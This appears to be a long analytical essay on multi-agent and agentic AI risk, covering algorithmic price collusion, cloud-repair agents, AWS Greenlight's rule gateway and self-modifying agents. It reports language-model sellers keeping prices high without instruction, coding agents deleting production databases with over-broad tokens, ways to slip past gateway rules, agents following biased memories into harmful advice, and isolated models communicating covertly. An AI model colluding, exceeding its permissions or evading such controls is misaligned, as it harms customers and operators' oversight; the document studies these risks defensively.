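Germany requires petrol stations to report their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study how margins (price minus cost) changed.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's four authors, list the four signs they used:

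- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

For each sign, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two signs had their sharpest breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

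Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for encouragement from headquarters, which local managers don't control. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average, but not at stations without local competitors.

In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing; in two-station markets, a single adopter made no difference. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 percent when all stations adopted, compared with markets where none did. The notice for a later talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 percent, and the difference remains unexplained. Reviews still quote an older figure of 28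 percent for two-station markets, from the 2020 working-paper version of Assad and colleagues' study.

Stations did not gain from the software if they had no competitors or were the only one to adopt it. They should have gained if it had only helped them predict demand. After adoption, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This makes undercutting less attractive, much as punishment did in the simulation.

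This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that algorithms taught themselves to collude. Nobody outside the companies knows how the software works or whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, attributes the German case to software from one widely used supplier, a2i Systems, and writes that nobody has yet documented self-taught collusion in a real market. A supplier knows that its product will compete against itself when neighbouring stations buy it, and could design it with that in mind. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software to settle which explanation is right.

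### Sellers that are language models

Language models weaken the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market like Calvano and colleagues'. The models read the price history, wrote plans for themselves and set the next price. They reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and further tests suggested that the models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

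A language model already has general knowledge about business, so it does not have to discover punishment by trial and error. This makes the result more worrying in practice, because the operator cannot count on having years of slow learning in which to intervene. Fisher (2025) adds that such agents are much cheaper and more accessible to businesses than other pricing models.

Sellers can also divide a market instead of raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms decided how much of several goods to produce. The firms had persistent memory but could not communicate, and they came to specialise in different goods. The paper also describes 2026 work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited biases in the language models that shopped for customers.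 A regulator who compared only the sellers' prices might miss this.

### Which limit would work

Limiting shared data is the easiest safe bound for a regulator to enforce on such a market, and it is what American authorities have mostly demanded. It stops a software company from collecting competitors' confidential figures and using them to advise each one. It would not have stopped the simulated sellers from keeping prices high, because they saw only each other's public prices. Hiding those prices would make it harder for sellers to punish each other for price cuts, but customers need them to compare shops.

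Banning algorithms that remember rivals' prices might not prevent high prices, although the behavior of the sellers without memory suggests it could help. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners without memory restricted supply even more than those with it. They also cite work on pricing systems that ignore competitors, which can underestimate how readily customers switch and so charge too much by mistake.

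Regulators could instead test the algorithms. Clark and Ershov suggest running them through simulated scenarios before use and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This is difficult because ordinary competitive shops also match their competitors' price cuts. Testing an algorithm against a standard opponent could also be misleading. When Calvano and colleagues paired their sellers with new rivals, most of the extra profit disappeared at first, so an algorithm that colludes with its usual rival might pass. The regulator would have to test the actual competitors together and repeat the test as they learn.

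A limit on outcomes, such as a maximum margin, applies whatever the cause of high prices, but setting it requires knowing the competitive price. A formula gives that price in the simulation, whereas regulators of a real market have to estimate it from incomplete information about costs and demand. If they get it wrong, they could punish an efficient firm or permit a cartel. Outcomes are probably more useful for deciding where to investigate than for setting a fixed cap.

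Harrington proposes a test of this kind for software from an outside supplier. In his model, the average price adopters charge rises with the number of adopters if firms coordinate their adoption, but does not depend on that number if they decide independently. The German margins seem to fit the pattern for coordinated adoption, but algorithms that firms bought independently could produce the same pattern if they later learned to collude. Harrington's model does not include such learning, so someone using the test could mistake learned collusion for an agreement. Harrington discloses that a defendant in litigation over hotel pricing hired him after he had begun the study.

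### The law and the cases of 2026

In most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result, according to Clark and Ershov. Authorities look for communication between competitors, but self-taught algorithms can keep prices high without it. Fisher reports no consensus on whether existing American antitrust law covers such algorithms.

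The major American cases do not raise this question because they concern shared software and data. The largest involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that it gathered private data from competing landlords and made it hard for property managers to reject its recommendations. In the 2025 settlement, the department demanded that RealPage stop collecting such data, as McGlinchy (2026) reports in *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*.

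RealPage then argued that the federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, which the states disputed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) also reports that one landlord, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents.

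A federal court has also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. A legal expert quoted in the article warned that this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The judge in the District of Columbia's suit against RealPage and several landlords has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

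In June 2026, three California drivers sued about a dozen companies over petrol prices, including Walmart, 7-Eleven and Kalibrate, which supplies the others' pricing software. They allege that stations upload private price data and that the software uses it to keep prices up. Kalibrate denies the claims. California amended its antitrust law in 2025 to make clear that firms may be fixing prices if common software leads them to charge a common rate, even if they never communicate directly. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the wording as too broad. McGlinchy describes the suit as a test of the amendment.

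Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, went further in 2018. It suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms involved in an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. It also raised the possibility of making software suppliers liable. Neither proposal would by itself outlaw high prices that two algorithms had reached independently.

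### Whether safety belongs to the agent or the group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) generalizes from problems of this kind, arguing that AI systems will commonly interact and adapt to one another, and that some risks appear only when they do, or become much harder to manage. On this view, evaluators have to assess the agents as a group as well as individually.

Pricing supports the argument better than the rack example, in which two permitted requests together exceeded the power cap. An engineer who knew the rack's total could see at once which joint action was wrong. A price of 1.78 from one seller is harmless if the other charges 1.47, because customers can buy from the other seller. An auditor examining either algorithm would find no forbidden price, no message to a competitor and no instruction to collude. The German result also supports the argument, since a trial at one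 station in a two-station market would have shown no effect on margins.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, one expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. The same expert thought proper controls on deployed systems could deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks. Another respondent feared people would lose track of millions of interacting agents.

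Stopping individual agents may be enough against cyberattacks, as the first expert argues, because each agent's part is usually forbidden already. This does not work for pricing, where neither seller does anything that a control would block.

A more serious objection is that nobody can assess the whole population of pricing algorithms in a market. It has no owner, and its members change every week. Twenty pricing products allow 210 possible combinations in a two-seller market and 8,855 in a four-seller one, even before counting the ways each product changes as it learns. A firm can be held to a limit on its own algorithm, but it cannot be responsible for rivals whose code it has no right to see. Asking them for the code could itself break competition law.

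This is a strong argument against requiring complete tests of every population before anyone may deploy an agent. It doesn't rule out limits on individual agents, which can protect a group if someone chooses them with the group in mind, as an operator does by allowing two autoscalers five spare cores each. For prices, nobody yet knows which individual limit would work, so an authority that can see the whole market has to keep measuring what customers pay.

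## Language-model agents that operate cloud systems

Unlike the pricing programs in a market, the programs that run a cloud platform have a single owner, who can read their code. Even so, in October 2025, two copies of one of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) own programs interfered with each other and started an outage at the largest cloud provider that lasted more than 14 hours. Neither copy learned or used a language model, so the outage is a useful baseline for the language-model agents that now do similar work.

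### Two copies of one program

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Software finds it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the addresses of machines. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity and replaces broken hardware, so programs keep the directory up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that one can keep working if another fails.

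On the night of 19 October, two Enactors collided (the plan numbers here are invented):

1. Enactor A checked that its plan, number 10, was newer than the plan in force. It was, so A began updating the directory entries one by one, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Enactor B took plan 50 and quickly applied it to every entry.
3. A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced plan 50 with plan 10. It did not repeat its check, which was out of date by then.
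4. B started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted plan 10, which was now in force.

The main entry then contained no addresses, and the deletion prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS and restored the entry by hand at 2:25 a.m.

Repairing the entry caused further problems. The program that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew a lease on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When the program tried to renew them all, the work took so long that leases timed out again before it finished, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the managers, and new servers began launching again about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

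The new servers came into service before their network settings reached them, so automatic health checks failed on machines that were otherwise healthy. The checks removed machines from service and returned them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered another safeguard, which took whole groups of load balancers (machines that spread requests over servers) out of use. Engineers had to turn that safeguard off to restore capacity.

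AWS announced a change for each of these failures:

| What went wrong | What AWS changed or promised |
|---|---|
| An old plan replaced a new one | Switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault and added protection against wrong plans |
| The server manager could not catch up | Tests of its recovery procedure |
| Network settings arrived late | Limits on incoming work that depend on the length of the queue |
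| Health checks removed too much capacity | A cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove |

A common protection against the first failure is to compare plan numbers in the same step as the write, so that nothing can change between the check and the action. Such a guard can be too strict, because an agent with an outdated list of servers may still be right to restart a crashed service. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) therefore measures how precisely these guards separate dangerous actions from harmless ones when language-model agents operate infrastructure.

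### Agents that repair a provider's network

A language-model agent can read alerts and logs, work out a likely cause, and run commands through software tools. Unlike a program such as the Enactor, it can attempt repairs that nobody has programmed in advance, but its next command is harder to predict.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a group of such agents that repairs network faults at "a major cloud provider". Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. Four agents divide the work:

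- The intake agent classifies the incident, judges how urgent it is, and decides whether the system is able to handle it.
- The planning agent identifies the likely cause and writes a repair plan, including what counts as success and when to give up.
- The execution agent locks the devices it needs, records their current state and carries out the plan one step at a time.
- The verification agent checks the devices afterwards, watches for a relapse, and reverses the repair if the checks fail.

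If an agent does not respond in time, the system passes the incident to a person.

The plans draw on playbooks, which are written procedures for particular faults. The system records how engineers solve incidents, extracts the common steps and tests the resulting playbook against past cases. It keeps revising the playbook as the agents use it. The agents' behaviour can therefore change in operation even if the underlying language model stays the same.

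Fixed software outside the language model limits what the agents can do. It restricts each agent to certain devices, caps how often the agent can act and how many devices it can affect at once, and estimates which customers a failed repair would harm. If the estimated harm is too great, the software blocks the repair and calls a person. Critical decisions also need agreement between several separate runs of a model, although this helps less if the runs make the same mistake.

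The amount of human approval depends on the agents' record:

| Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest a repair that a person carries out |
| 1 | Carry out a repair after a person approves it |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing the repair afterwards |
| 3 | Act without a person, for approved kinds of incident |
| 4 | Also revise their own procedures in light of the results |

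To move up a level, the agents must do well for a minimum period on five measures: success, speed, needless repairs, reversals, and how often people overrule them. Too many failures with one kind of incident move them down a level for that kind, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. This is a sensible way to hand over control gradually, but a good record applies only to the version of the playbook that produced it, so operators who let playbooks change should probably increase supervision again after a major revision.

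Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They make a needless repair in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and none of these repairs has visibly affected customers.

Malik gives no number of incidents and no list of the categories, so it is hard to tell how impressive this is. If well-understood faults made up 40 percent of all incidents, resolving 90 percent of them would cover only 36 percent of the total. Even a rate just under 5 percent would mean almost 500 needless repairs in every 10,000 cases, and each repair changes something on a working network. The absence of visible harm is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many chances there were for something serious to happen.

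Malik also says that incidents that spread across several areas, such as networking and computing, require coordination between separate autonomous systems, and that this coordination is still under development. The October outage spread from the directory to the servers, then to the network and the load balancers, and a repair in one area overloaded the next.

### Repairs that an agent can undo

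*STRATUS* (2025), a research system from the University of Illinois and IBM, also divides detection, diagnosis and repair among language-model agents. Its main addition is a safety rule called transactional no-regression, which requires that agents be able to undo a repair and that a completed repair not leave the cloud system worse than before.

Suppose a service has three active alerts, and an agent restarts one component, which raises the number to five. STRATUS undoes the restart, which brings the number back to three, and the agent tries something else. If the second attempt leaves one alert, STRATUS keeps the change. The system may get worse during an attempt but not from one completed attempt to the next. Undoing failed attempts also keeps the effects of wrong guesses from accumulating and obscuring the original fault.

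STRATUS's success rate across several language models was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents must repair faults in test systems. Those systems had no real customers, so the result is stronger evidence that undoing actions helps an agent find a repair than that the rule would protect a live cloud.

The rule requires that only one agent change the system at a time, that undoing a change restore the earlier state, and that each attempt include only a limited number of commands. It also depends on a good measure of the system's health. STRATUS may keep a harmful repair if the harm to customers triggers no alert, and it may undo a good repair if a jump in demand raises alerts while the repair is under way.

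Allowing only one agent to make changes avoids collisions like the one between the Enactors, but it doesn't suit a platform where many agents must act at once. Undoing a change is harder on such a platform. If one agent raises the checkout service from four copies to six and another then raises it to eight, restoring the first agent's saved state would return the service to four and erase the second agent's change.

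*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes this problem and proposes that each task carry an identifier through every system it touches, and that each system record what the task changed. The program coordinating the agents could then reverse one task's changes by restoring a saved version or, where none exists, by taking a compensating action, such as refunding a mistaken charge. The paper leaves open how much to reverse when a long task fails, and when an agent should repair a half-finished job instead.

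Some actions have no adequate compensation. An agent cannot recall a password it has sent to a stranger, and it cannot restore a database after deleting the data and the backups. Operators have to prevent these actions.

### Two deletions

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. By the founder's account, the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and the token permitted any operation, including deletion. The backups were on the same storage and were deleted too. Nothing restricted the agent to the permissions its task needed. A supervisor watching the agent could hardly have stopped it, because nine seconds is too short to understand what is happening.

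Amazon had a similar problem with Kiro, its own coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment it was working on in December 2025, which interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours. Amazon called this a user error because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. But the agent's behavior also mattered, since a permission that is harmless for a careful engineer may be dangerous for a program that treats deletion as a reasonable repair.

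### How AWS Greenlight works

In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that limits what agents can do. It builds on an earlier product, AgentCore Policy, which worked outside the agent and checked its requests against rules. Customers write those rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source permissions language. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* reports that AWS uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the policy language is correct. Such a proof gives confidence that the software applies a rule as written, but the rule may still be bad.

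Greenlight helps with writing the rules and checks them before they take effect. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, describes the process:

1. A team states its rules in ordinary language. Greenlight can also draft rules from the company's procedures, its security standards and the agent's past behaviour.
2. A language model helps turn the rules into formal logic.
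3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical statements, looks for any order of tool calls that the rules would allow but should not.
4. The team corrects the rules, and a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them on every call. The gateway refuses any tool or network destination that the team has not explicitly approved.

A company might begin with the rule "never delete a database without a backup". It could express this in logic as "for every database d, the agent may call delete(d) only if it has already called backup(d) during the same task". If the agent requests a deletion before backing up the database, the gateway blocks it. The agent cannot see or change the rule, so a misleading instruction hidden in a document might lead the agent to try the deletion, but the gateway would still block it.

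No team could test every order of calls. An agent making twenty calls with ten tools has 10²⁰ possible sequences, before counting the different values each call can contain. The solver instead checks whole classes of sequences at once. In the backup example, it might find that the rules let an agent make a backup, delete it, and then delete the database. The team could then add a rule that the backup must still exist when the agent deletes the database.

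The solver also checks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and e-mail people outside the company could leak the records, even though either permission alone may be safe. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the service searches for such combinations, as well as for gaps and conflicts in the rules.

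Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, sees the real progress in this advance checking and in rules that depend on what has already happened in a task. Enforcing rules outside an agent is not new. AgentCore Policy does it, as does an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in April 2026.

### Amazon's arithmetic

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used a calculation to explain why agents need such a service. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports Garman's figures: an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through without one is

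(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

or about 37 percent, so Garman was close.

The calculation treats one error as a failed task, but an agent that runs the wrong diagnostic command can often notice and run the right one. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If they came in bunches of ten at the same average rate, about 90 percent of runs would have none, but the rest would go badly wrong. A misunderstanding at the start of a task can easily cause such a bunch.

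Blocking an error also does not complete the task, so Greenlight's case is stronger for preventing damage than for raising the success rate. If half of the agent's errors broke a rule and the gateway stopped all of those, the chance that a run had no harmful error would rise to about 61 percent, but the chance that the agent made no error at all would still be 37 percent. In the other runs, the agent would have to find a permitted way forward or ask for help.

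### What the proof leaves to trust

A successful check shows that, under the solver's assumptions, no sequence of calls the gateway permits can break the formal rule. Whether this keeps customers safe depends on several of those assumptions being true.

The formal rule has to express what the company wanted. If "large refunds need a manager's approval" becomes a rule about single refunds above $500, an agent may issue two refunds of $300 to the same customer. The solver would not block them, because the rule permits both. Dickson says that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not that it is the right rulebook. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS article, adds that some instructions cannot be translated into formal rules at all. A company can set a maximum refund, but a person has to interpret a request to use good judgement with upset customers.

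*Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article from before the launch, describes automated reasoning as controlling agents' actions "with full coverage" at a fraction of the cost of manual checking. The objections above also qualify this claim, because the coverage is full only for the rules that someone has managed to write down.

Tools must also report their actions accurately. According to Dickson, AWS acknowledges in its documentation that the analysis relies on each tool's own report of what it did. The proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified." The backup rule has the same weakness, because a backup tool may report success after saving an empty file. The October outage included a small example. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding,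 but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. If a rule forbids deletion when the environment is "production" and the tool also accepts "prod", the agent can delete the production database by using the shorter name. A rule that permits deletion only in "test" would block deletion under either name. Teams can avoid many such gaps by listing what an agent may do and blocking everything else.

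Finally, every action has to pass through the gateway. Greenlight checks the gateway that the customer specifies, but according to its documentation, this does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another one. An agent with a spare access token, like the one at PocketOS, could bypass the gateway entirely. The operator must remove other routes and keep passwords and tokens out of the agent's reach.

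Dickson also says that some questions go unanswered, and praises AWS for documenting such cases. The operator must then either block an action that may be useful or allow one that nobody has proved safe.

Another limitation in cloud operations is that the solver checks only tool calls, whereas a shield for a server room uses a model of how the room heats up. A rule can stop an agent from restarting more than five servers an hour, but whether the remaining servers can handle the load depends on demand at that moment. The gateway would need an accurate measurement of demand and a rule that uses it.

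### Who approves the changing rules

After deployment, Greenlight continues to propose better rules when an agent encounters new situations. The team compares each proposed rule with the old one and decides whether to approve it. AWS expects agents to need fewer human decisions over time as a result.

With this approach, people approve rules instead of individual actions. Bellamkonda points out that people who approve every action eventually start to miss things, so fewer decisions should help. But a mistaken approval now matters more, because one bad rule can allow thousands of bad actions. Drafting rules from past behaviour is also risky. If an agent has been deleting old logs for months without causing a problem, a rule that allows this will look reasonable, even though an investigator may later need the logs. The solver can help by showing what a proposed rule would newly allow, provided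 the team has stated what must never happen.

### Several agents behind a gateway

The AWS preview does not yet cover several agents acting together. AWS plans to support multi-agent systems eventually, according to CBINEWS. Until then, an operator can put each agent behind a gateway and enforce rules for each one, but a dangerous combination of actions may be split between agents that each follow their own rules.

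For example, one agent may have permission to read customer records and write files to a shared folder, but no way to contact anyone outside the company. A second may have permission to read the folder and e-mail outsiders, but no access to the records. Greenlight is designed to find this risk when a single agent has all four permissions. If it checks the two agents separately, both can pass even though a customer's record can still leave the company through the folder.

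Checking agents together is a much larger problem than checking each one separately. Two agents that each make ten calls in a fixed order can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three agents can do so in more than five trillion. A solver need not check every ordering individually, but it needs a model of everything the agents share.

Each Enactor in the October outage followed a reasonable sequence of checking the plan, applying it and cleaning up. A solver examining one Enactor alone would have found no fault. To find it, the solver would have had to consider two Enactors at once and allow for a long delay between one's check and its write. AWS could also have prevented the deletion with a rule about the directory itself, that no program may delete the plan in force. This rule would work for any number of programs acting in any order, as long as the software enforcing it looked up the current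 plan at the moment of deletion and allowed no other change between the lookup and the deletion.

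## Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools and weights

The playbooks in Malik's network-repair system change as the agents use them, so the agents may act differently a month after engineers approved them. Other language-model agents can change much more of themselves. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what this does to safety. They studied four routes, each of which leaves a gap in any test done before deployment:

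- Memory: the agent stores records of past tasks and reads the relevant ones before a new task. The language model stays the same, but the earlier test ran it without those records.
- Tools: the agent writes small programs and keeps them, or adopts other people's. The earlier test covered neither the new programs nor new uses of old ones.
- Workflow: the agent changes how it divides up a task, for example by producing three answers and choosing one. Engineers may have tested each step but not the new combination.
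- Model: the agent trains its language model further, which changes the weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The earlier test was of a different model.

### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao and colleagues tested the memory route with SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work. Its success rate rose from 46 to 60 percent over three rounds on 50 programming problems, and they then asked it to write malicious software. They tested the workflow route with AFlow, which ran 20 rounds of search for a better way to organise programming tasks. For the model route, they used Absolute-Zero models, which invent coding tasks, solve them and train on the results.

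| Route | Model | Measure | Before | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refused to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe response to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The researchers tried three simple mitigations. They told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, told AFlow's selection step to avoid unsafe answers, and trained the Absolute-Zero model further on 1,000 safe examples. Each improved safety, but none restored it to its original level.

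AFlow's seemingly harmless new workflow produced three answers and picked the best. This is sensible for programming, but when the request is for malware, the most complete answer is also the most dangerous.

All four Absolute-Zero models that the researchers tested became less safe, even though the tasks the models had invented contained nothing harmful. Safety fell gradually during training. SEAgent, a computer-operating agent that trains on tasks of increasing difficulty, completed unsafe actions in 55.3 percent of tests after self-training, up from 39.5 percent before.

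Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, and the second was riskier and allowed the agent to reuse it. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. In nearly half of those cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical, then reused it to update one configuration file on a production system, which could have deleted every other configuration file there. The study did not compare these agents with agents that write new code each time, so the 65.5 percent figure does not show that reuse makes agents less safe.

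Agents were also bad at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.3 percent of those projects. Asking that model to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69 percent.

The memory result also has a weakness, because the "after" test both added the memories and encouraged the agent to learn from its past successes. That instruction may explain part of the drop in refusals. *SEABench* (2026) uses a better control, pairing each self-changing agent with one that stays the same over 48 sequences of tasks. With more recent models, the self-changing agents completed more tasks but often caused safety failures that the unchanging agents did not.

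### How good ratings teach a bad habit

Suppose a medical agent advises 100 people with chest pain, five of whom are having a heart attack. If it reassures everyone, the 95 healthy people are grateful and rate it 97 out of 100. The other five are in hospital or dead and leave no rating, so the average is 97. If it sends everyone to hospital, the 95 healthy people resent the wasted day and rate it 5, while the other five rate it 100, so the average is below 10. An agent that learns from these ratings will learn to reassure everyone, including people having heart attacks, even though every rating is honest.

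Shao and colleagues gave agents a memory in which reassuring people had succeeded in 99 percent of cases and sending them to the emergency room had succeeded in 1 percent. When a user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and deep breathing, citing the success rates. In a customer-service version, a user asked about the exchange policy and the agent refunded their latest order, because refunds had earned the best ratings.

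The researchers tested seven models on 40 such cases. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted badly in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the memory, no model acted badly in any of the cases. Telling the models to treat memories only as references cut the average rate of bad behavior from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand and made them extremely one-sided, so the test shows what a biased memory can do but doesn't measure how often real feedback produces one. They also let a memory build up over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. In the ten rounds before that, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It is unclear how realistic the ratings were, because the rating instructions printed in the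 paper concern a drone seller and reward only lying.

An agent can also save a bad procedure that someone deliberately taught it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write reusable skills, which are saved instructions for a kind of task. For example, a user asks for a set-up script that sends private settings to an outside address and has the agent save it as the standard. When someone else later asks for the standard set-up, the agent leaks their settings. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm while doing harmless tasks.

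When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of later harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. Shao and colleagues found that harmless practice made agents less safe, but they tested the agents afterward with mostly harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues used harmless ones. Harmless practice may weaken an agent's refusals without leading it to harm people who ask for nothing wrong.

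### Agents that learn from one another

If agents share a memory, one agent's bad lesson can reach all of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as contagion. In experiments reported in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), successful violations spread quickly through groups by imitation. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studies whether agents escalate or dismiss an alert, a decision familiar to cloud operators. Its agents influence each other only through a memory of their last five interactions, so testing one agent alone would miss this influence. Isolation can also fail. In 2026, research models that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through a shared internal service. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examines this incident in its United Nations brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

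*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no society of agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe at the same time. Its proof, experiment and anecdotes support this claim to very different degrees.

What they proved is that an isolated group cannot gain information about human safety standards. Let π* be the standard and Θₜ the state of all the agents after round t. In isolation, each state depends only on the one before, so

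I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about the standard. A photocopy of a photocopy likewise cannot contain more of the original than the first copy did. But the inequality allows the information to stay the same. It therefore does not show that safety must fall.

Wang and colleagues add assumptions to get a decline. In their model, agents train on a sample of N of their own outputs. A safe behaviour that makes up a share p of those outputs is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1/1,000 and N = 1,000, that is about 37 percent. They also assume that behaviour missing from the sample tends to become rarer, which makes it more likely to be missing next time. This assumption is plausible for rare situations such as emergencies, but isolation alone does not produce the decline without it.

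One remedy the paper suggests is returning the agents to an earlier safe version when they drift too far, which also undermines its use of the word "impossible". A group could store that version and a fixed test for drift before it is isolated, and then recover without learning anything new from people.

In one experiment, two small systems of agents built on Qwen3-8B became easier to trick into harmful answers and less truthful over 20 rounds. One system trained its models, while the other accumulated memories. In the system that trained its models, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, so the agents were already fairly unsafe at the start. The experiment had no comparison group that received outside feedback, so it is hard to tell whether isolation caused the decline.

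The rest of the argument relies on examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there developed an invented religion and joined a discussion about destroying civilisation. Wang and colleagues explain such episodes by analogy with entropy, the tendency of closed physical systems towards disorder. Selected posts cannot show how common this behaviour is, or that the agents became less safe after joining. In one case that the paper classes as collusion, an agent published a secret access key and others gave it sound advice to replace the key.

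### Going back to an earlier version

Shao and colleagues recommend keeping every version of an agent, testing each change before it takes effect and having a reliable way to go back to an earlier version, but did not test these measures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that must check permissions before they act. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run.

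One edit saved the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every test, but when the researchers changed the system so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without changing the token, it kept acting after losing permission. In 22 of 48 runs, a system that chose programs by their old test scores kept using an unsafe one, although its archive contained a correct alternative every time. Rerunning the tests under the new conditions led to a passing program in all 48 runs, but fresh tests still found unsafe behaviour in six of them.

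If the current program is unsafe and every proposed replacement fails, a system that only rejects bad changes will keep running the unsafe program. Under Zhang and colleagues' better rule, the system switches to an older version that passes the current tests, or pauses if there is none. In their main experiment, systems using this rule ended with correct programs, and running costs fell by more than 43 percent on average, not counting the cost of testing.

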